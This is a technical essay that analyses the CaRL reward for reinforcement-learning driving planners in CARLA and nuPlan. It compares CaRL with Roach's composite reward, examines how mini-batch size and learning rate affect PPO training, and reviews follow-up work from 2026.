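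Finally, the soft penalties break the cancellation, because each stretch of road counts in proportion to how well the car drove it. This is intentional. A car that speeds through a stretch can't go back and drive it again for the full reward. The limit of 100 points still holds, but the theorem doesn't apply to the complete formula.

### Do the design principles hold?

Jaeger and colleagues state three principles for their reward. The obtainable reward is finite, the reward specifies what to do and not how to do it, and the best policy under the reward is also the best under the benchmark score.

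CaRL gives no reward for time itself, so a stationary car gains nothing by waiting longer. This matters more than the reward being finite, which alone would not prevent a car from waiting at green lights. Roach's return is also finite, since it cannot exceed 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, yet Roach still learned to wait.

The description "what, not how" is only partly accurate. The policy has much more freedom than Roach. It can choose any speed up to the limit and use any lane in its direction of travel, because the lane-centre factor uses the nearest lane, not a planned one. It can also stray 30 metres from the route before the episode ends, compared with 3.5 metres for Roach.

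The lane-centre factor rewards a particular way of driving, and without it the policy ignored lanes. It also penalises lane changes, because it falls to 0 at the marking between two lanes and averages about one half over the manoeuvre. A three-second lane change at 30 km/h reduces the reward by a little over 1 point, about as much as the terminal penalty for a crash.

The time-to-collision factor also relies on a hand-written rule, which moves every road user forward for one second at constant speed, in five steps, and checks whether the car's outline overlaps another. The rule ignores the possibility that a driver is about to brake or give way, so it can penalise a merge that would have gone well. It determines only which situations count as dangerous, whereas Roach's desired speed in effect chose an action for the car.

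The comfort factor probably has less influence in CARLA, where its limits allow braking at up to 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. Jaeger and colleagues had no human reference values for CARLA's vehicle physics, and they warn that the resulting ride might be uncomfortable in a real car.

The third principle holds for a perfect drive, because a car that completes its route without fault earns all 100 points and a Driving Score of 100. Imperfect drives can rank differently by reward than by score. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7, but the car drives on afterwards. In CaRL's training, either fault ends the episode.

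A car that runs a red light after 20% of its route and makes no other mistake gets a DS of 70, while a car that hits vehicles after 90% and 95% gets 36. But in training, the first would collect only 19 points before discounting, and the second would collect 89. The reward and DS share an optimum, but no trained planner is perfect, and among imperfect planners a higher reward doesn't guarantee a higher DS.

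This mismatch has one advantage, because a car could raise its DS by stopping early. A car that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a ten-kilometre route has a DS of 20 × 0.6², or 7.2, after two kilometres. If it completes the route, its DS is 100 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that DS can fall as route completion rises, especially on long routes. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), stopping after one kilometre of a long route raised the score without any improvement in driving.

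Participants in CARLA's public leaderboard had discovered this too, and CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 to remove the advantage. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. The car in the example now scores 8.3 after two kilometres and 12.5 if it finishes. CaRL was developed for the old score, but its reward never had this loophole. Driving on is worthwhile unless the car expects to crash within about ten metres.

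### What the nuPlan score leaves out

A reward that matches a benchmark score also omits what the score omits. nuPlan's closed-loop score (CLS) does not count red lights or stop signs, so Jaeger and colleagues dropped both penalties when they adapted CaRL to nuPlan, and removed stop signs from the policy's input. Another reason was that human drivers regularly cross red lights and stop signs in the recorded data, partly because of labelling errors, so a perfect record would be impossible. The resulting policy has no incentive to stop at a red light except to avoid a collision, and its CLS does not measure whether it stops.

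This version of the reward also drops the blocked and route-deviation penalties, because sensible thresholds are hard to choose for 15-second scenes. This leaves two hard penalties, for collisions and for leaving the drivable area. A collision doesn't count if the car is stationary, since replayed vehicles can't react to it. The soft penalties needed only small adjustments. The lane-centre factor allows half a metre of deviation, because a good driver may have to move over for parked cars. The comfort limits come from human driving and are much stricter than in CARLA, with a maximum braking rate of about 4 m/s².

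A larger repair was necessary because nuPlan always runs for the full 15 seconds, even if the car completes its route earlier. After that point there was no progress left to earn and little reason to avoid a crash. Policies trained this way drove aggressively to make quick progress and paid less attention to collisions. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a survival bonus:

$$r_t^* = (1 - s)\, r_t + \frac{100\, s}{N}$$

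Here $s$ is 0.6 and $N$, the number of steps in a scene, is 150, so the car earns 40% of its original reward plus 0.4 points for every step it survives. If it completes its route after ten seconds and then crashes, it now loses the bonus for the remaining 50 steps, or 20 points.

With this bonus, the nuPlan reward has more than one source. A car that stood still for the whole scene without a hard penalty would collect 60 of the 100 points. It could not prolong the scene to collect more, because the length is fixed, but it would still earn reward just for time passing, unlike in the CARLA version.

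Jaeger and colleagues tuned a second nuPlan version to the score. Instead of multiplying progress by the factors for time-to-collision, speeding and comfort, they added these terms to it, with the same 5:5:4:2 weights as in CLS. The score rose by about 2.5 points in both kinds of traffic. They also doubled the number of training samples, so the new reward may not account for the whole gain.

This version is a composite reward with a familiar local optimum, which is to stay parked. A parked car satisfies the terms for time-to-collision, speed and comfort, which make up 11 of the 16 parts of the sum. In nuPlan, training escapes this optimum early, partly because each scene starts with the car moving at the human driver's speed. In preliminary CARLA experiments, the same kind of reward made the driving worse because policies got stuck standing still. Jaeger and colleagues recommend it only for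 maximizing the nuPlan score.

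## What happened when the two kinds of reward were trained at larger scale?

When Jaeger and colleagues enlarged PPO's mini-batches, Roach's reward produced a car that hardly drove, while CaRL's produced a much better driver than before. They then scaled up training with CaRL's reward alone, so their evidence against composite rewards comes from a fairly small experiment.

### The mini-batch test

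Jaeger and colleagues first had to retrain Roach because its original training contained none of CARLA's staged hazards. Its training code did not work with the software that produces these hazards, so they rewrote it. They then retrained Roach on 10 million samples, or about 12 days of driving at ten steps a second, and it scored 22 DS on longest6 v2.

Part of the weakness came from the PPO settings. Roach's published settings make 960 updates on each batch of driving data, at a very low learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the network). The standard Atari settings make 16 updates at a learning rate 25 times as high. With the Atari settings and the same reward, Roach scored 33 DS, and training took 22 hours instead of 32. It gained one more point when the car took the mean of the policy's action distribution instead of the most likely action.

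This improved Roach, which scored 34 DS, was the baseline for the reward comparison. Each score below is an average over five training runs with different random seeds, and each trained policy drove the 36 routes three times. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

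To get the larger mini-batch, Jaeger and colleagues collected four times as many simulator steps before each round of updates. The policy trained with Roach's reward did not drive at all on many routes. It earned high rewards for position and heading but low rewards for speed. By the end of training, it had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer.

The two large changes in the table are very unlikely to be due to chance. The composite reward's fall from 34 to 2 is about ten times its standard error (a measure of how much a difference varies by chance), and the simple reward's rise from 21 to 38 is about three times its standard error. But the gap between their best results, 34 and 38, is barely larger than its standard error. So on 10 million samples, the two rewards did about equally well when each had the mini-batch size that suited it. At 256, the size in Roach's published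 settings, the composite reward was 13 points ahead, so it is understandable that researchers preferred it.

### From 10 million samples to 300 million

Large mini-batches are useful in practice because they speed up training. Jaeger and colleagues' single-GPU setup collected 144 samples a second, so 300 million samples would have taken 24 days. With 128 simulators on one eight-GPU server, they needed a week, even though simulator crashes roughly doubled the training time.

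The policy from this run, trained with mini-batches of 16,384, is the final CaRL. It achieved a driving score (DS) of 64, averaged over three training runs instead of five. The same design scored 31 when trained on 10 million samples with mini-batches of 1,024. Route completion rose from 63% to 82%.

The baseline here is 31 rather than 38 because Jaeger and colleagues had made several other changes in the meantime. The table lists every step from Roach to CaRL, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

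| Change | DS |
|---|---|
| Roach with its published settings | 22 ± 14 |
| Atari settings for PPO | 33 ± 10 |
| Mean action instead of most likely action | 34 ± 7 |
| CaRL's reward | 21 ± 11 |
| Mini-batch of 1,024 instead of 256 | 38 ± 3 |
| Three passes over each batch instead of four | 40 ± 2 |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network | 42 ± 4 |
| Extra inputs for the critic | 41 ± 3 |
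| Action distributions limited to a single peak | 41 ± 2 |
| Wider view, with the route drawn only at intersections | 31 ± 7 |
| 300 million samples and a mini-batch of 16,384 | 64 ± 2 |

The second-to-last change, an input image that covers a larger area, lowered the score by ten points, but Jaeger and colleagues kept it. Roach's image reaches 30 metres ahead, 8 metres back and 19 metres to each side. A car at 80 km/h covers 30 metres in less than a second and a half, so the policy often can't see fast traffic in time to react. The new image reaches 78 metres ahead, 50 back and 64 to each side, but its lower resolution makes objects smaller and the task harder to learn. Jaeger and colleagues report that the wider view hurts performance when data is scarce but is important for scores above 50.

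A design can therefore perform worse than another on 10 million samples and still be the better choice for 300 million, so we should be careful about using the Roach reward's results at 10 million to predict how it would do at 300 million.

The last row differs in both the amount of data and the mini-batch size, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The larger run used 30 times as many samples but made only about twice as many updates, roughly 55,000 against 29,000, because each mini-batch was 16 times as large. With only two data points, it is also hard to tell whether CaRL was still improving at 300 million samples.

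### Comparison with other planners

Jaeger and colleagues ran all the planners below on longest6 v2 themselves. The last two columns are collision rates, so lower is better.

| Planner | How it was made | DS | RC | Pedestrians hit | Vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning, simple reward | 64 | 82 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
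| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning, composite reward | 22 | 77 | 0.45 | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning, composite reward | 7 | 39 | 0.97 | 2.55 |

PDM-Lite reads from the benchmark software which hazard is about to appear and with what parameters, an advantage no real car could have. It also has special rules for some hazards. It is slower than CaRL, averaging 12.5 km/h against 16.4.

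CaRL's two main failures are missing highway exits, which lowers its route completion, and being hit from behind by cars that run red lights, which CARLA counts as CaRL's fault. PlanT completes more of its routes but hits more pedestrians and vehicles, so their driving scores are almost equal.

The Think2Drive result is the weakest evidence about rewards. Jaeger and colleagues guessed some of the settings for their version, which learned inside a world model rather than with PPO, using about 1.9 million samples from the CARLA simulator itself. The original paper reported 56.8 DS on what it called the official test routes, but Jaeger and colleagues doubt that these routes were unmodified. They checked the number against a hypothetical driver that handles 84% of hazards, Think2Drive's own reported success rate, and has a DS of 0.6.

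### How much of the gain comes from the reward?

CaRL leads Roach by 42 points, but 12 of those came from better PPO settings and the mean action, which Jaeger and colleagues applied before they changed the reward. The new reward and the larger mini-batch together added 4 points. The other 26 came from the later changes and above all from scale.

Jaeger and colleagues did not train a policy with the Roach reward on 300 million samples, so it is unclear how much of the gain of 26 came from the simple reward. If the Roach reward could not also have scaled, the simple reward made the whole gain possible, but otherwise the change of reward may have contributed very little.

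The collapse at a mini-batch of 1,024 suggests that the composite reward could not scale, but the policy may also have had too few updates. With the number of samples fixed at 10 million, quadrupling the mini-batch cut the number of updates from about 156,000 to 39,000. The failed policy had just begun to accelerate when training ended, and it might have learned to drive with as many updates as the successful one had. Fewer updates can't fully explain the collapse, since CaRL's reward improved under the same cut, but they may matter more when the policy first has to escape a local optimum.

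The learning rate may also have been wrong for the larger mini-batch. Researchers often raise it when they enlarge the mini-batch, because the averaged updates are less noisy. CaRL's final run used the same initial rate as the Atari settings, so Jaeger and colleagues apparently did not raise it. Roach is sensitive to this setting. When they gave it the Atari learning rate but kept its other published settings, its score fell from 22 to 2, as low as in the mini-batch test, even though the reward was unchanged.

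The Atari settings also lack Roach's training aid for blocked cars, the only tool its designers had built to keep cars from standing still. The mini-batch test of the Roach reward therefore seems to have been run without it. Training with that reward still reached 34 DS without the aid at the smaller mini-batch.

The two rewards also differ in their termination rules, not only in whether they add or multiply their terms. A policy that can accelerate but not steer will leave Roach's 3.5-metre corridor almost at once, which ends the episode, while CaRL's limit is 30 metres. The narrow corridor could therefore have helped make driving unattractive. Training with Roach's sum under CaRL's termination rules would separate the two effects.

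Roach's is also the only composite reward in the mini-batch test. Think2Drive's would have been an interesting second case, because it rewards distance travelled and so gives the car a direct incentive to move. In their abstract, Jaeger and colleagues claim only that PPO fails on "a popular version" of composite rewards. In their conclusion, they claim more broadly that trade-offs between reward terms prevent scaling. The experiment supports the first claim much better than the second.

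The traffic in CARLA followed rules and scripts, so it was competent from the start. In self-play, the other cars would have run the same policy, so they would have started untrained and would have stopped driving if it did. That could have made standing still safer, or it could have removed the danger that made driving unattractive. We can't tell which from this experiment.

### A composite reward that did better on nuPlan

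In the same paper, the tuned version of CaRL, which adds time-to-collision, speed and comfort to progress, beat the simple version on nuPlan's Val14 in both kinds of traffic. This result is the clearest evidence against a general rule.

| Planner | Samples | Mini-batch | CLS, replayed traffic | CLS, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL, simple reward | 500 million | 4,096 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
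| CaRL, tuned to nuPlan | 1 billion | 8,192 | 93.9 | 93.1 |
| PDM-Closed, hand-written rules | – | – | 92.8 | 92.1 |

According to Jaeger and colleagues, this was the first time a purely learned planner had beaten PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. In reactive traffic, it also scored within a point of GIGAFLOW while using a thousandth of the samples.

The mini-batch of 8,192 is eight times the size at which the Roach reward failed. So PPO can optimise a sum of several terms with large mini-batches, even when a parked car scores well on three of the four terms.

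It is less clear that the sum is the better reward, since the tuned version also had twice as many samples. In replayed traffic, comfort rose from 89 to 97 and progress from 94 to 96, while the collision component of the score stayed at about 97, so the gain did not come from avoiding more collisions. Comfort has a weight of 2 in 16, so its rise accounts for about one of the 2.6 points gained. We would expect this from a reward that gives comfort the same weight as the benchmark does.

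Jaeger and colleagues attribute the success partly to the moving start in nuPlan, which forces even an untrained policy to drive for a while. They add that replayed vehicles might hit a parked car because they don't react to it. The second reason seems weaker, because their own rules ignore collisions that happen while the car is stationary.

The paper gives no scores for the preliminary CARLA experiments in which composite rewards did worse. If its explanation is right, whether a composite reward fails depends on the car's starting speed as well as on the reward formula and the mini-batch size. Starting CARLA episodes with the car already moving would test this directly.

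### Follow-up work in 2026

Jaeger and colleagues presented CaRL at the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025, and several groups have since built on its reward or compared themselves with it. The largest of these projects is *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi. Its privileged planner, DriveRL, learns from scratch with PPO in scenes from nuPlan, and its reward combines adding and multiplying:

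$$r_t = h_t + (1 - d_t)\left(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is a penalty for colliding or leaving the road, and $d_t$ is 1 if such an event ends the episode and 0 otherwise. The bonus $g_t$ is 0.5 when the car first comes within 1.5 metres of its goal and 0 otherwise. The six factors $q_{t,k}$ lie between 0 and 1 and cover lane crossing, distance from the lane centre, the kerb, comfort, time-to-collision and speeding. An episode lasts up to 110 steps, or 22 seconds.

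*DriveZero* multiplies the six factors so that a good result on one criterion cannot offset a serious fault on another. CaRL also multiplies its factors by progress, but DriveRL does not. Under DriveRL's reward, a car parked neatly in its lane would presumably score close to 1 on every factor and could collect about 1 point over the episode, twice the bonus for reaching the goal. DriveRL learned to drive anyway. Its scenes also start from recorded traffic, so the explanation may be the same as for the tuned version of CaRL.

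*DriveZero* reports that a larger mini-batch improved training, as it did with CaRL's reward. Training was at a far larger scale than CaRL's, with mini-batches of 20,480 on each of 96 GPUs and about 52 billion steps in 21 hours. DriveRL scored 95.2 on Val14 in replayed traffic and 94.3 in reactive traffic, ahead of both versions of CaRL. The network, the simulator and the amount of data all differ, so these scores can't show which reward is better.

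DriveRL also includes a small test of whether such a reward works in self-play. In one variant, the policy drove up to ten of the surrounding vehicles as well as its own. The best self-play run averaged 93.1 over six nuPlan tests, compared with 93.0 for the standard version. *DriveZero* suggests that the benchmark doesn't show any benefit because its reactive vehicles follow IDM, so interacting with them more naturally doesn't earn a higher score.

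Another of its experiments shows why nuPlan scores are a doubtful way to judge rewards. Adding a reward term for obeying red lights cut the rate of violations from 3.9% to 2.0%, but it also lowered all six nuPlan scores by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because the benchmark doesn't count red-light violations.

In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied CaRL's reward to camera-based driving. They started from a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and text and outputs a driving plan. The model had learned by imitating an expert and scored 18.4 DS on longest6 v2. They froze its vision and language parts and used PPO with CaRL's reward to train a small network that corrects the planned path and speed. After 100 million samples with mini-batches of 4,096, the score had risen to 39.9, and the share of routes driven successfully had risen from zero to a quarter.

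This shows that the reward is useful beyond privileged planners. It doesn't test the reward's weakest point, which is getting an untrained policy moving, because Shi and colleagues started with a model that could already drive. *CRAFT* (2026) borrows from CaRL more loosely. Its rewards for fine-tuning driving policies draw on CaRL's ideas of progress, keeping to the route and safety, but they penalize faults such as driving in the opposite lane at each step.

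Comparisons with CaRL need care because it has two sets of nuPlan scores, one for a simple version and one for a tuned version. *TerraZero* ranks its own self-play policy ahead of CaRL, which it lists at 90.6 in reactive traffic. That is the simple version's score, and the tuned version scores 2.5 points higher.

The self-play comparison by Distelzweig and colleagues bears most directly on the claim that extra terms prevent scaling, since neither of their policies got stuck. However, it does not isolate the effect of the extra terms, because the basic penalties for a collision and for leaving the road also differed, from 0.5 in the simple reward to 3 in the composite one. The comparison also varied the reward and the surrounding traffic but not the mini-batch size, the variable that separated the two rewards in CARLA.

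## Why might a summed reward fail when batches grow?

Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches smooth the optimisation, which makes PPO more likely to get stuck in a local optimum, in this case standing still. They did not test this hypothesis, and three other explanations also fit their results. The larger mini-batch may have left too few updates, the terms of the Roach reward may conflict early in learning, or CaRL's reward may gain more from averaging. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

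### Less noise to dislodge the policy

PPO follows the gradient, the direction of change in the network's weights that raises the return fastest. It can't compute the gradient exactly, so it makes an estimate from each sample and averages the estimates over the mini-batch. The random error that remains is the gradient noise. If the samples are independent, the variance of this noise is inversely proportional to the mini-batch size $B$:

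$$\text{Var}(\hat{g}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the averaged estimate and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single-sample estimate. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gives the general form of this rule. Increasing the batch from 256 to 1,024 samples divides the variance by four and the typical error by two.

In the mini-batch test, the noise probably fell by less than it would have with independent samples, because the extra samples came from running the same eight simulators for 51 seconds per round instead of 13. A parked car sees almost the same thing from one step to the next, so averaging more of its samples removes little noise.

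A toy model shows how noise could help a policy escape from standing still. Let $x$ be how much the car moves and $y$ how well it steers, both between 0 and 1, and let the return be

$$R = x\,(y - 0.4)$$

A parked car gets a reward of 0. A moving car gets a positive reward if its steering is better than 0.4 and a negative one if it is worse. With $x$ for movement and $y$ for steering, the gradient is $y - 0.4$ for movement and $x$ for steering. A car that steers badly therefore gets a higher reward by moving less, which also slows its learning about steering. If training follows this gradient exactly, in small steps, a policy learns to drive if $x + y$ starts above 0.4 and ends up parked if it starts below.

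Suppose a policy starts at $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0.25$, just short of the line. If each update adds a random error to $x + y$ with a standard deviation of 0.05, a single update carries the policy over the line about 16% of the time. Halving the standard deviation reduces this to about 2%. Noise can also push a policy back across the line, but a policy that already drives well is too far from it for this to matter.

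In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six image and speech recognition networks with mini-batches of 256 and again with mini-batches of a tenth of the training data. Both versions fitted the training data about equally well, but the large-batch networks were up to five percentage points less accurate on new data. Keskar and colleagues argue that noise helps small-batch training escape sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the error steeply, and move towards flatter ones.

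This is only a loose parallel to the driving result. The large-batch networks did well on their training objective and worse on new data, whereas the Roach policy failed to earn its training reward. The cause of the networks' accuracy gap is also disputed. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributes it to fewer updates, not to the batch size. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), the gap disappears when large-batch training gets enough updates.

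Jaeger and colleagues did not measure gradient noise, so their evidence for the hypothesis is that the policy stood still, as a policy in this local optimum would. But they also report that it had begun to accelerate by the end of training, which a policy without enough noise to escape should not have done. It may instead have been on a plateau, where the reward rises in the right direction but very slowly.

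One test would be to repeat the failed run but compute each update from only 256 of the 1,024 samples in the mini-batch. This would restore the original noise without changing the number of updates. If the loss of noise caused the collapse, the policy should drive again. If slow progress caused it, discarding three quarters of the data should make the results worse.

Keskar and colleagues' test could also work for driving. They trained a network with small mini-batches, saved it after each pass through the data, and continued training each saved version with large mini-batches. Switching after only a few passes did not improve accuracy on new data. For the Roach reward, researchers could increase the mini-batch size from 256 to 1,024 once the car can drive. If its driving then kept improving at the normal rate, the larger mini-batch would be a problem only at the start of training.

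### Too few updates

Jaeger and colleagues don't report the number of updates in each run, but their hyperparameters imply it. The failed run collected 4,096 samples per round and made 16 updates from them (four mini-batches, four passes), so its total was

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{4{,}096} \times 16 \approx 39{,}000$$

The same calculation for the other runs gives the following totals.

| Run | Samples | Samples per round | Updates per round | Total updates |
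|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either reward, mini-batch of 256 | 10 million | 1,024 | 16 | 156,000 |
| Either reward, mini-batch of 1,024 | 10 million | 4,096 | 16 | 39,000 |
| Final CaRL | 300 million | 65,536 | 12 | 55,000 |
| CaRL tuned to nuPlan | 1 billion | 32,768 | 16 | 488,000 |

The failed run may simply have stopped too early, though this is an inference from these counts and does not appear in the paper. The learning rate also falls linearly over a run, so the updates were smallest just when the policy was starting to accelerate. The nuPlan-tuned reward, a sum that did train with large mini-batches, had more than 12 times as many updates as the failed run.

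A larger mini-batch makes each update more accurate, so a quarter as many updates can make more than a quarter of the progress. How much more depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change of weights. PPO usually uses Adam, which divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) explain in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* that, as long as noise dominates the gradient, a mini-batch four times as large halves the gradient's typical size, and Adam's division cancels this out. Each update therefore moves the weights about as far as before but makes about twice as much progress in the useful direction.

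If training makes a quarter as many updates and each is twice as effective, it makes half the progress. To make up for this, Hilton and colleagues multiply the step size by the square root of the factor by which the batch size changes. Under this rule, Jaeger and colleagues would have had to double their learning rate from 0.00025 to 0.0005 for a mini-batch four times as large, but they apparently left it unchanged.

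Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a language model on mathematics problems with GRPO, a variant of PPO without a critic. When they doubled the batch at a fixed learning rate, the model needed 67% more samples to reach the same accuracy. When they also raised the learning rate by the square-root rule, it needed no more samples than with the original batch.

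These figures allow a rough estimate of how far the failed driving run should have progressed. By the square-root argument, 10 million samples would have taken it as far as 5 million take a run with mini-batches of 256. If the 67% penalty applies to each of the two doublings, the equivalent is about 3.6 million. Slow progress alone would not explain the score of 2 if the learning curves for the smaller mini-batch show that those policies already drove well after 4 or 5 million samples.

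A shortage of updates can't be the full explanation, since CaRL's reward improved under the same cut and the final CaRL needed only 55,000 updates. Roach's published settings also count against it. They make about 781,000 updates, but at an initial learning rate of only 0.00001. If that rate stayed constant, the learning rates of all the updates would add up to 7.8. The sum for the failed run is about 4.9, assuming its rate falls to zero, but each of its updates should have been about twice as effective. By this crude measure, the failed run had at least as much opportunity to learn, yet the published settings produced a policy that drove. Those settings, however, included Roach's training aid for blocked cars, which again suggests that the difficulty lay in getting started.

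The most direct test is to train the Roach reward for longer with mini-batches of 1,024. With 40 million samples, it would get the same 156,000 updates as the successful run. The learning rate would have to decay over the whole run, or the extra updates would have little effect. This would take just over three days at the 144 samples a second of Jaeger and colleagues' single-GPU setup. If the policy still didn't move, that would be strong evidence against this explanation. If it drove, that would support the explanation, though any remaining noise is also more likely to dislodge the policy from standing still over more updates.

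### Costs that come before the benefits

The toy model assumed that moving with poor steering lowers reward. Roach's formula has this property, and the penalty is hardest to offset at low speed. On a clear road, a car at speed $s$ earns $s/6$ more per step than a stationary one, but it loses 0.5 for each metre it is off centre and 1 for each radian its heading is off.

| Speed | Reward gained per step | Distance off centre that cancels it | Heading error that cancels it |
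|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.17 | 0.33 m | 10° |
| 3 m/s | 0.5 | 1 m | 29° |
| 6 m/s | 1 | 2 m | 57° |

A car at full speed can steer quite badly and still earn more reward than a parked one. But to reach full speed, it must first pass through lower speeds at which small steering errors cancel the gain from moving. If it drifts off centre and then stops, it also keeps incurring the position penalty while stopped.

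The way PPO evaluates actions makes this worse. With Jaeger and colleagues' settings, the weight on rewards after an action falls by about 6% per step, to roughly a third after 1.7 seconds. Beyond that, PPO relies mostly on the critic's estimate of the return, which is unreliable early in training. A car that accelerates at 3 m/s² needs two seconds to reach full speed. When PPO evaluates the decision to accelerate, the steering penalties therefore take effect before the reward for full speed does.

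A policy also can't learn to steer while the car is stationary, because turning the wheel doesn't change the car's position or heading. But the reward discourages moving until the policy can steer. This explanation fits the failed policy, which had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer.

CaRL's reward has much less of this conflict because it penalizes moving badly only when the car hits something or runs a red light. In the toy model, this would correspond to a threshold well below 0.4, so most policies would start above it.

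The success of the nuPlan-tuned sum gives this explanation some support, because vehicles in nuPlan start out moving, so the policy gets feedback on steering from the first step. A similar sum failed in CARLA, but the two setups also differ in traffic and simulator, and possibly differ greatly in the number of updates.

Conflict between the terms can't explain the collapse alone, because the Roach reward has the same terms at both mini-batch sizes and trained well at 256. The conflict can explain why the policy has a difficult phase at the start, but something about the larger mini-batch, such as the reduced noise or the slower progress, must then have kept the policy from getting past it.

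Researchers could test for a conflict by multiplying Roach's terms instead of adding them. The speed reward would stay the same, and factors between 0 and 1 for position and heading would replace the penalties. The policy would get the same information about good driving, but moving badly would no longer earn a negative reward, except at the end of an episode. If this version learned to drive with mini-batches of 1,024, the cause of the failure would be adding the terms rather than using targets.

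Another version could keep the sum but start the position and heading weights at zero and raise them once the car moves. A third could make these terms potential-based, which would reward a car for improving its position but not for staying in a good one. All three versions would have to keep Roach's rules for ending an episode, since those rules may also discourage driving.

### Noisier feedback gains more from averaging

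CaRL rewards progress at every step, so its reward is not sparse in the usual sense. But it gives less guidance about individual decisions than Roach's target speed does, which makes credit assignment harder. We therefore expect gradient estimates to vary more from sample to sample under CaRL's reward, so averaging over a larger mini-batch should help more than it does under Roach's.

McCandlish and colleagues make this kind of reasoning precise with the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, it is the total variance of the single-sample gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient:

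$$B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

With the best step size for each mini-batch, an update from a mini-batch of size $B$ makes a fraction $1/(1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B)$ of the progress that a noise-free update would make, where $B_{\text{noise}}$ is the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues predicted larger noise scales in complex reinforcement-learning tasks, partly because credit assignment is difficult.

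Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Roach reward has a noise scale of 200 samples and CaRL's reward has one of 10,000. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 means a quarter as many updates for the same number of samples. With the Roach reward, progress per update rises from 56% to 84% of the maximum, or 1.5 times as much, so total progress falls by 63%. With CaRL's reward, progress per update rises from 2.5% to 9.3%, or 3.7 times as much, so total progress falls by only 7%.

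In this model, a larger mini-batch hurts a noisier reward less, but still doesn't help it. CaRL's score, however, rose from 21 to 38 on the same number of samples, most likely because of the learning rate. Noisier gradients require smaller steps, and 0.00025 may have been too high for CaRL's reward with mini-batches of 256. Averaging over 1,024 samples would then have reduced the noise enough for that rate to work.

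If so, a mismatched learning rate could explain both results. A rate of 0.00025 might suit the Roach reward at a batch size of 256 and CaRL's reward at 1,024. It would then be too low for the Roach reward at 1,024, making learning too slow, and too high for CaRL's reward at 256, making updates too erratic. Jaeger and colleagues don't report tuning the learning rate separately for each reward.

Researchers could easily test this without large mini-batches. By the square-root rule, quadrupling the mini-batch at a fixed learning rate should have about the same effect as halving the learning rate at the old mini-batch size. Researchers could train a policy on each reward with mini-batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.000125. If the Roach policy stopped driving and the CaRL policy improved, the results would depend on the ratio between learning rate and mini-batch size, not on large mini-batches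 themselves. The test would not show whether less noise or slower progress was responsible, because a lower learning rate reduces both noise and the speed of progress.

Researchers could also measure the noise directly by computing many mini-batch gradients from a single half-trained policy under each reward and comparing how much the gradients vary. No one has done this for these two rewards.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) used PPO to train a language model on mathematical reasoning, with a reward only for correct final answers. With four times as many questions per batch, the accuracy of the model's most likely answers rose from 59.1% to 60.1%, but the accuracy of randomly sampled answers hardly changed. The gain is in the expected direction but far smaller than CaRL's.

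### Do large batches cause the same failure outside driving?

PPO can train with much larger batches than any in Jaeger and colleagues' experiments. McCandlish and colleagues cite agents for the video game Dota 2 that trained on batches of more than a million time steps. Other researchers who had trouble with large batches describe slow learning or an early plateau, and do not attribute it to a local optimum in a summed reward.

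In *SAPG*, Singla, Agarwal and Pathak (2024) trained simulated robot hands to grasp, throw and turn objects, with 24,576 simulators in parallel. Beyond a certain batch size, PPO stopped improving, and on some tasks it had no success. They blame duplicated data. PPO picks actions at random around an average, so with thousands of simulators many robots do nearly the same thing. Their method, SAPG, trains several different policies and combines their experience.

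Duplicated data could also be a problem if a car rarely moves, because most of its samples would show it parked. GIGAFLOW reduces this waste by discarding uninformative samples before each update.

A later experiment suggests that duplication was only part of the problem for the robot hands. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) noticed that Singla and colleagues had raised the mini-batch from 16,384 to 98,304 without changing the learning rate. When Beukman and colleagues returned to 16,384 and changed nothing else, both PPO and SAPG did much better, and the gap between them shrank. This resembles what happened with the Roach reward, except that here the cause was clearly the mini-batch setting rather than the choice of reward.

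Beukman and colleagues' main result counts against the idea that PPO generally needs noise to escape local optima. They distinguish the mini-batch from the total data PPO collects in a round. In their experiments, training stalled when the policy changed too much on too little data, because it kept jumping around an optimum. Collecting more data per round fixed this. In Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics world with a huge variety of tasks, the standard setup stalled within 10 billion steps. With over a million simulators, 512 times as many as in the standard setup, the policy kept improving for up to a trillion steps.

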